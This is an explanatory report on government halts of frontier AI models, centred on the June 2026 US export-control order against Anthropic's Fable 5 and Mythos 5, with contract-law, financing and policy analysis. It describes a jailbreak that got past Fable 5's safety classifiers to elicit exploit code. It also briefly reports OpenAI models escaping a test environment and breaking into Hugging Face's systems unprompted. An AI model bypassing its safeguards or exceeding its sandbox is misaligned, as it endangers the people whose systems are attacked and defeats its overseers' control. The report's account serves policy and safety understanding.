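# Government Halts on AI Deployment: Their Design and Legality, Force Majeure Claims, and the Prospect of Bailouts

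## Background: what a halt stops and who is owed what

A regulatory halt is any binding government act that stops a firm from offering or using an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Legislatures can impose one by statute, and agencies can do so through an order or a licence condition. A halt may cover only deployment (making a trained model available to users) and still allow firms to train new models. Governments scrutinize frontier models most closely, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Firms build and run these models using long-term contracts and heavy borrowing, so a halt has financial effects well beyond the firm that receives the order.

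In June 2026 the US government imposed such a halt. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, received an order at 5:21 on a Friday evening to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer and kept its other models running.

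On Monday morning the contracts around those two models all still existed. Business customers had paid for access and built products on the models. Anthropic still owed its cloud providers for computing capacity, and the cloud providers still owed rent to landlords and repayments to lenders. That halt ended after 18 days. In a year-long halt, the parties would have to settle which of these obligations still bind them and who bears the loss.

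### What a halt can stop, and in what form

A government can halt training, internal use, the first release of a model, or the continued service of a model already on sale, and the financial effects differ. A developer barred from training can keep selling its existing models and falls behind only as they age. A ban on internal use takes a working tool away from the developer's own staff. Blocking a first release prevents future income from a model that no customer depends on yet. Ending a service already on sale cuts off current income and takes away something customers have built on, so most contract disputes would arise from this kind of halt.

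Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion went to serving customers (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Serving customers brought in $16.3 billion. A halt on deployment alone would therefore remove nearly all of the company's income but leave most of its computing bill. A halt on training would spare the income and idle the more expensive activity, though whether that saved any money would depend on the supply contracts.

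The legal form of a halt determines how many firms it reaches and how quickly. A statute can bind a whole class of systems at once, including through a moratorium, a halt set in advance for a period or until stated conditions are met. Legislatures are slow, though, and the June halt came instead as an order to one firm. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's review of that summer, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, a US Commerce Department notice to one firm that a specific item now needs an export licence. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Such a letter requires a licence rather than forbidding the activity outright, and the government can then prolong the halt by refusing the application or leaving it unanswered. A court can also impose a halt through an injunction, an order to stop that a judge grants at a litigant's request.

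The definition excludes voluntary delays because nothing binding compels them, but it is hard to tell whether a delay is voluntary. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers after a government request. They also argue that the June letter, which was backed by criminal penalties, made the government's nominally voluntary review scheme coercive in practice. The difference matters in contract law because a firm that withdraws a product at a regulator's request has a weaker excuse for its customers than one that faced prosecution. Even the June order is open to dispute, since it barred service to foreign nationals only. An American customer could say that the government never prohibited Anthropic from serving Americans, and Anthropic could answer that it had no way to identify the foreign nationals among its users in 90 minutes.

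### The chain of contracts

A chatbot service involves a chain of seven kinds of party: lenders, chip makers, data-centre owners, cloud providers, AI developers, business customers and end users. Computing capacity passes down the chain and money passes up it.

Lenders in this industry often lend against one customer's contract. A cloud provider signs up a customer, borrows to buy the chips that customer needs, pledges the chips and the contract as security, and repays the loan with interest from the customer's payments. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes a recent loan to CoreWeave, a cloud provider that rents out AI chips and can draw the money in stages. CoreWeave's earlier loans were backed by customer contracts that lasted as long as the debt. The new one runs for about five years without contracts that last as long, so its lenders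 are also counting on renewals or new customers.

Some chip makers now guarantee part of their buyers' debts. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports a $63 billion arrangement from October 2026 in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion and the financiers would lose the remaining $11 billion. These losses depend heavily on the sale price, which would depend on the type of halt. Rival developers could still buy the chips after a halt on one developer, but few would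 want to after a moratorium on the whole class of models.

Data-centre owners supply buildings, power and cooling, and collect rent under long leases. In its first-quarter report, CoreWeave (2026) says that its data-centre leases have initial terms of five to fifteen years and that it has about $10 billion of liabilities under operating leases of all kinds.

Cloud providers fill those buildings with chips and sell the computing capacity, mostly through advance commitments. These commitments produced 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in the quarter, and a single customer accounted for 45%. At the end of March the company had a backlog of $98.8 billion in contracted services to deliver over the following seven years. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the backlog had reached $104 billion by August. A backlog like this reassures lenders only as long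 as the customers can pay.

The AI developer buys computing capacity and sells access to its models, by subscription or by volume of use. Its purchases are large, and many are fixed. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, an account of a draft share prospectus from September 2026, puts Anthropic's minimum spending at $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft, over seven to ten years regardless of usage. Other deals are easier to cancel. Anthropic could end most of an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice. The big cloud companies are also investors in Anthropic and its competitors, so a developer that failed to pay for capacity could be in dispute with its own investors.

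Business customers build the model into their own products and sell those, usually by subscription. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026), for example, the design-software maker Figma built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies, and it warned its investors in May that government action against Anthropic could hurt those sales. The end user, at the bottom of the chain, pays the seller of the finished product or pays nothing, and has no contract with anyone further up.

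A court looks at each of these contracts separately. Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a litigation firm's guide, warns that a party can win relief under one agreement and remain fully exposed under the next, because their wording, remedies and governing law may differ. The developer is in the most awkward position. The halt has made its performance under its downstream contracts unlawful, which is one of the strongest excuses in contract law, but under its upstream contracts it owes money, and paying is still lawful.

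### The contract terms

A force majeure clause is a contract term that excuses a party from performing when listed outside events prevent it. A caterer's contract, for example, might release the caterer if a flood closes the road to the wedding. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers stress that the clause excuses only what its wording covers. New York courts require the clause to name the event that prevented performance, while Delaware courts have enforced broad catch-all wording between experienced companies. The lawyers add that a clause may only extend a deadline and leave payments due as before, so the relief it grants can matter more than whether a qualifying event occurred.

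Where the contract has no such clause, the law supplies narrow defaults. Impracticability excuses performance that an unexpected event has made unlawful or extremely difficult. Crowell & Moring's *Business Disruption and Commercial Contracts (Part 3)* (2020) gives the example of a factory that cannot fill its other orders because the government has commandeered it to make ventilators. The doctrine grew out of the older and stricter doctrine of impossibility, which English judges set out in 1863. In that case, a concert promoter had rented a music hall that burned down before the concerts, and the court excused the party that had promised it. RVCC's *Performance and Discharge*, a chapter of a college textbook, lists a government prohibition among the standard grounds for impossibility.

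The Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that US states have widely adopted, goes further for sellers of goods. A seller who obeys a government order in good faith does not breach the contract, even if the order later proves invalid. Under that rule, a halted developer could comply first and litigate later without owing its customers anything in the meantime. But this part of the code governs goods, and access to a model running on someone else's computers looks more like a service.

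Higher cost alone rarely excuses a party from performing a contract. Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, cites a shipping case in which the closure of the Suez Canal raised the carrier's costs by about 14% of the contract price, and the court refused to excuse the carrier. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring say the default doctrine will probably not release anyone from a duty to pay money.

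Frustration of purpose applies when a party can still perform but an unexpected event has destroyed the point of the contract. In the classic case, from 1903, a man rented rooms to watch a coronation procession that was postponed when the king fell ill, and the court released him from the rest of the rent. Judges have applied the doctrine narrowly ever since. Johnston describes a Los Angeles car dealer who tried to escape his five-year lease when the government banned sales of new cars during the Second World War. The court held him to it because the landlord had agreed to let him sublet or use the premises for any other legitimate purpose. A developer with rented chips and one halted model is in much the same position. It can train something else on the chips or use them to serve its older models, so it would struggle to show that the rental had lost its value.

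The length of a halt also matters. Seyfarth, another law firm, points to a rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, that a temporary obstacle suspends a duty but normally does not end it. The party must resume once the obstacle is gone, unless the delay has made performance materially more burdensome. An 18-day halt would easily fit that rule.

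Two other contract terms determine in advance who pays. Under a take-or-pay term, the buyer promises to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses it. If Anthropic spends less than it promised under its agreement with Google, for example, it must pay the difference, and similar terms apply with Amazon. A change-in-law clause determines who bears the cost when the law changes. A homeowner might agree, for instance, to pay the builder extra if a new fire code requires sprinklers. Such a clause is useful when performing the contract is still legal but has become more expensive, a situation that force majeure clauses often don't cover.

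Both default doctrines depend on the event being unexpected, and a halt is less surprising than it used to be. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that actions like the June order could happen again. A company that has given this warning will find it harder to argue that the next halt was unexpected, at least under contracts it signs afterwards.

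### Compensation, damages and bailouts

Compensation, damages and a bailout can all put money in the hands of someone whom a halt has hurt, but on quite different grounds.

Compensation is money that the state owes by law. In the United States, it is mainly owed for a taking, which is government action against property that the Constitution requires the state to pay for, such as a city seizing a strip of someone's garden to widen a road. Damages are money that a contract partner owes for breaking a promise. For example, a builder who walks off the job owes the owner the extra cost of having someone else finish. The excuse doctrines determine whether damages are owed. If the law excuses the builder, the owner bears the extra cost.

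A bailout is public money or guarantees given to keep a failing firm or industry alive. The government has no legal duty to provide one, so no firm can sue for it. A backstop is a public promise, made in advance, to cover losses or guarantee debts. Private companies make similar promises to each other. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, must buy whatever capacity CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032. Both public and private promises create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss, as when people with full insurance on a hire car park it less carefully.

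A halted developer could have no legal claim on anyone. Its suppliers have broken no promise, so they owe it no damages, and the state owes it no compensation unless the halt amounts to a taking or a statute provides for payment. The developer would then have to live on its own cash, renegotiate with suppliers or fail, and a bailout would become a political issue. Supplier guarantees complicate matters because they may lower the risk for individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system, according to Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia quoted by UA.News.

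### Why the kind of evidence matters

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many legal scholars argued that lockdown orders should excuse businesses from their contracts under the default doctrines. Johnston reviewed the decisions and found that courts almost never agreed; when they did excuse a party, it was nearly always because a force majeure clause covered the lockdown. Anyone who had relied on the scholarship alone would have predicted the wrong outcome, and it would be easy to make the same mistake about AI halts. Each kind of evidence on them has limits. An actual halt shows what one government did over a few weeks, which is weak evidence about a year-long halt. A bill binds nobody until it passes. Contract wording sets out what the parties promised, but judges decide how broadly an excuse applies, mostly in disputes about rent, molasses or oil. Company accounts give the size of the commitments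 but usually omit the clauses that would release the company from them. Other industries that have been through halts had very different debts and political allies. Predictions about a rescue are arguments about what politicians would do under pressure they have not yet faced.

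## Halts that have happened: AI systems withdrawn by government order

Governments have seldom forced an AI system off the market. The best documented case is the June 2026 halt, which was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

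### Three days on sale

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company released a new model of the same class in two versions. Fable 5, the version for general use, refused certain requests on cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations for defensive security work.

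Fable 5's safeguards relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who got past a classifier would most likely reach only harmless material, not anything useful for an attack.

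A week before the launch, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The review was voluntary, and lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence.

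The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way around part of its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*.

The account of what happened next comes mostly from unnamed officials. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, says that officials checked the findings with the National Security Agency and believed they had proof. They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information and made no commitment, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision.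 The export controls followed soon after. Not withdrawing the model voluntarily may have helped Anthropic with its customers, because it left the company with a stronger contractual excuse.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

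Anthropic cut off Americans too, and checking users' nationality at login would not have prevented this. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers explain that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, such as a sales platform or an automated agent, so Anthropic would also have needed to know who was using its customers' tools.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and published its response the same evening. It argued that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other commercially available models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop essentially all new frontier releases.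 It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

Over the next two weeks the company tested its claim about other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one piece of exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic wanted this result, but anyone with access to those models could check it, and many outside specialists sided with the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred security and technology executives, from firms including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration that weekend to lift the ban. Some of them were losing a tool they wanted, so they were not neutral either.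 One signatory, Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode, told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it patch the hole.

The order is easier to defend given what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. The company also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who considered both statements might treat a small breach as a reason to act before a large one. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to judge a bypass by what it exposed or by what a worse one could expose. The more cautious standard is awkward for the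 government, though, because federal staff had worked with Anthropic on testing the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, when the risk of a worse bypass was just as real.

Some observers doubt that safety was the reason for the order. Gizmodo's reporter suspected that it had more to do with Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which began earlier that year. Others pointed to Amazon, which sells rival models on its own cloud platform. Roytburg also mentions reports that Amazon took its findings to Anthropic before going to the White House, which would fit a more innocent explanation. Nobody has produced direct evidence of a hidden motive on either side.

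### The return and its price

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks that weekend, and nobody outside the talks could say how long they would last. During the halt, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that Fable 5 would most likely return around 22 July, with an 80% range from June 2026 to January 2027. Customers had little better information for deciding whether to wait or rebuild their products on another model.

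On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and let the company restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government could vet the few organisations that used it. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 to direct users and promised to bring it back to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as it could.

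Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as his reasons for lifting the restrictions, according to a DW report based on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company's own list is longer. It promised government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help them, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for joint research. It also promised to work with other developers on a voluntary security standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic would have offered without the halt.

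Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. According to the company, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had shut the model down. However, the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding work than the old one did.

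Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers object that he set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no procedure. The commitments also bind only Anthropic, so other developers cannot tell which standard would apply to them. For a lender or customer signing a multi-year contract, the possibility of another letter probably matters more than the 18 days already lost.

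Anthropic has proposed filling the gap with a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on the gain over existing tools. But the scale has no legal force, and the Commerce Department does not have to accept a developer's scoring of its own model.

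### What the halt cost

Organisations doing security work lost the most. Anthropic had given more than 150 of them access to Mythos earlier that month, and many were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the halt left defenders less time to prepare before attackers could make full use of similar tools. She also thought a ban on foreign nationals would split engineering teams that depend on them, so by her reasoning even a perfectly enforced order would have done damage.

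Ordinary Fable 5 customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover and which already handled the requests that Fable 5 refused. Switching still took some work. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers advised customers to trace every tool that might call either model, including tools set to adopt the newest version automatically, and to check whether promises to clients or industry rules allowed a replacement. A bank, for example, might have to validate the older model for a new task before using it. The government gave these customers no notice and no say in the settlement. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few could have built much on it.

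Anthropic's shares did not yet trade on an exchange, so the quickest price signal came from a small derivatives market. Traders Union's *Anthropic shutdown order hits pre-IPO share market* describes a contract on the trading platform Hyperliquid that traders use as a proxy for the expected share price. The contract fell 3.7%, or about $60, to about $1,627 on the Saturday after the order. It had traded above $1,800 in the days after the launch, so most of the decline came before the fall that the article links to the halt. Open positions came to only about $8.6 million, for a company valued at nearly $1 trillion, and a few traders could have moved the price.

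Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November was a better test of how investors viewed the risk of another halt. The company reached a value of $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Investors had read in the prospectus that a halt like June's could happen again, and they still bought. This suggests that they expected any future halt to be short or narrow, or that they thought the company's growth was worth the risk, though the share price alone doesn't show which.

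The halt had no obvious effect on revenue either. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Augment Pulse, an investment newsletter, cites a projection of $10.9 billion from before the order. But the controls were in force for only 18 of the quarter's 91 days, and they covered only two models, which had only just gone on sale. Had Anthropic stopped all sales for those 18 days, it would have lost about $2.3 billion at the quarter's average rate.

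Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames competition from better models and customers' difficulties with Fable 5's data-retention rule, and does not mention the halt. Under that rule, Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks. The company adopted the rule before the order, so any sales lost because of it resulted from the company's own precautions.

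### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress complained more about how the government had acted than about the halt itself. On 18 June, with both models still offline, four members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that export law requires, and whether other unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked when officials had first contacted Anthropic, whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on restoring access. They set a deadline of 26 June, the same day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return.

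Five Democratic senators went further in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August to the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury and to senior White House officials. They objected to the government's unpredictability but did not want it to be passive. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without anyone instructing them to. Spencer Fane's lawyers consider that incident qualitatively different from the Amazon finding, and they describe no order against OpenAI in response.

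The senators asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. Several concern the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so (especially for foreigners inside the United States), the officials who decide, and the role of outside experts. The senators also asked how a company could present evidence, correct a fault or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Other questions covered protection for customers and allies, and whether the government's approach was pushing buyers towards Chinese models.

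Perhaps the senators' most searching question was what legal authority the government relies on when it informally asks a company to change a model under threat of an export penalty, and how it records such requests. In June, for example, Anthropic built a new classifier and made a series of promises to get its models back, though no statute required it to do either.

The senators mainly argue that customers who cannot predict their access to American models will make plans that do not depend on them. They report that the share price of a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June halt, but this is weak evidence, because many things can move a share price and a rise does not show that any customer switched. Their fear is still reasonable, because a business choosing a supplier for several years will care about a risk it cannot estimate.

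On the day the senators wrote, the administration announced that it had completed its voluntary framework for reviewing new models. It did not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it, Fortune (2026) reported.

### A request, a ban and a privacy order

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows that a government can restrict a model without issuing an order. The company announced the model on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and limited it to a small group of early testers. Gizmodo reports that the White House offices for cyber and science policy requested this limit after weeks of talks. OpenAI had proposed a staged release, but Lutnick then phoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to advise against even that until other agencies had signed off. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI said publicly that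 this process should not become the long-term default, but that it was complying because doing so looked like the best route to a wider release within weeks.

Officials reportedly made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. In Anthropic's case, they had pointed to a specific hole in the safeguards. The effect on contracts also differed, because OpenAI's customers lost no service they were already using, and most had no promise of GPT-5.6 by a certain date. OpenAI bore most of the cost as delayed income, which an outsider would struggle to measure. It complied two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so it knew what might follow a refusal.

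The longest-running measure against an AI firm concerns the government's own purchases. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Gizmodo notes that no American company had received that label before. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

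The direct cost to Anthropic was small, since government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, an account of the prospectus. The company still warned that the February measures could cause material losses, because the government's opinion of a supplier can influence private customers and partners. Firms that sell to federal agencies have a particularly direct reason to worry, as Figma had told its own investors.

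Anthropic went to court to challenge the Pentagon's designations, which were made under two different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) recounts. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, after more than half a year of litigation. Courts can suspend an order before they decide a case, but a developer that lost most of its income to a halt could not count on a final ruling before it ran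 short of money.

An earlier halt took place in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in the country. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, more information for users about their data, and a way for them to object to its use in training. The authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 while the case continued.

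Like the June halt, the Italian order led to a shutdown wider than the prohibition itself. The regulator prohibited a way of handling data, and OpenAI withdrew the whole service because it could not run ChatGPT in Italy without handling data that way. Lawmakers who write a narrow order should therefore expect a wide shutdown whenever the firm cannot quickly separate the forbidden part of its service from the rest.

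### Delays that firms chose

In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had kept updating existing ones in the preceding months. The company also postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical employees to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei called the delays costly and said that no specific safety problem had prompted the postponement. He has also proposed legislation that would make every frontier developer slow down in similar ways.

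Anthropic did all this without a government order. It chose the date, kept selling its existing models, found other work for its staff, and can resume when it likes. But it has no government act to cite if it wants to pay a supplier less for chips it isn't using. A firm that slows down alone also gives its competitors time to catch up, which is why Amodei wants rules that apply to every firm.

The voluntary delay is useful evidence about pauses in training because the American and Italian measures all concerned who could use a model or its data, and none stopped a developer from training one. It is still an easy case, because it lasted six weeks at a time that suited Anthropic, which had prepared for the pause and had just raised money from the public.

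### From one firm to a whole industry

Customers got through June fairly easily because they could use Opus 4.8 or buy from OpenAI or Google. A moratorium on all frontier models would remove every American developer's newest products at once, leaving customers with older models or foreign ones. Their losses would depend on how much worse those alternatives were, which cannot be determined from the June figures. An industry-wide halt would be easier on developers in one way, since no domestic rival could take their customers while they were closed. A firm halted alone risks losing those customers for good.

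The short halts also ended because each developer could make a specific fix within weeks, such as training a classifier or adding an age check, and the government could then declare the problem solved. That may not be possible in a year-long moratorium, which would probably rest on a broader worry, for instance that nobody can reliably control the next generation of models. No single company could resolve that through negotiation. The Pentagon's measures, which have lasted far longer than the other restrictions, are closer to this situation because the dispute was about what Anthropic would permit, and the company had no technical fault to repair.

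None of these cases put much pressure on the chain of debt and rent behind the models either. Anthropic still earned money from its other products in June and could keep paying its suppliers, so no lender had to find out what chips or customer contracts were worth during a halt. At that quarter's average rate of sales, a year without revenue would have cost Anthropic about $46 billion, roughly 20 times the loss from an 18-day stop, while its minimum payments to cloud providers continued.

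The June order's practical effect is more likely to recur, because it depended on how companies serve their models. Any firm that had to apply a nationality rule within hours would have the same trouble identifying its users, and most would probably switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

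## Proposals: how a lawful pause would be designed

The June order reached Anthropic with no published criteria, no hearing and no end date. People had already proposed ways of halting AI that would settle these matters in advance, and many more have done so since, but none has been tried. The closest thing to a trial is the European Union's power to restrict models, which took effect in August 2026, although by early December the European Commission had not used it to take a model off the market. The proposals therefore show what their backers want and which problems they have considered, but not how long a halt would last, how developers would behave during one, or what it would cost.

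### From an open letter to draft laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories hoped that labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules during the pause. If the labs didn't act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter set only a rough threshold for which systems to pause and didn't specify an agency, penalty or procedure. No major lab stopped.

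OpenAI publicly favoured licences for powerful models at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The federal government later turned against regulation and opposed state laws too. Interest returned in 2026. On 4 June, eight days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic called for developers worldwide to agree on a temporary pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

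In late July, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wanted the tools ready but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

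*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out a more detailed plan. It rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a link between the pace of development and the state of the safeguards.

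*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest and the only one with a sponsor from each party.

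| Proposal | What sets off a halt | What it can stop | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | A date | Training above GPT-4's level | Labs, or governments if labs refuse | Labs ignored it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Left open | Automated AI development | Left open | A request |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Failed tests, or abilities that outrun safeguards | Training, release, research use of new models | Government | An essay |
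| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's consent to a review | Release, for up to 30 days | The developer | In force, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" (July text) | Development | Commerce secretary | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | Release | Commerce regulator | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or an emergency | Internal use, release, pace of growth | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
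| EU AI Act | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | Sale in the EU | European Commission | In force, unused against a model |

### What sets a halt off

The 2023 signatories tied their pause to dates. A date needs no testing and leaves little to argue about, but it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones. Their benchmark was GPT-4, and a law using it would now cover most new models on the market, including many that nobody worries about.

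Newer proposals usually start with a size threshold that determines which developers the rules cover, and leave the decision to halt for later. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10^26 calculations during training, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as much. Developers can estimate the figure before training, so they know early whether the rules apply. However, developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

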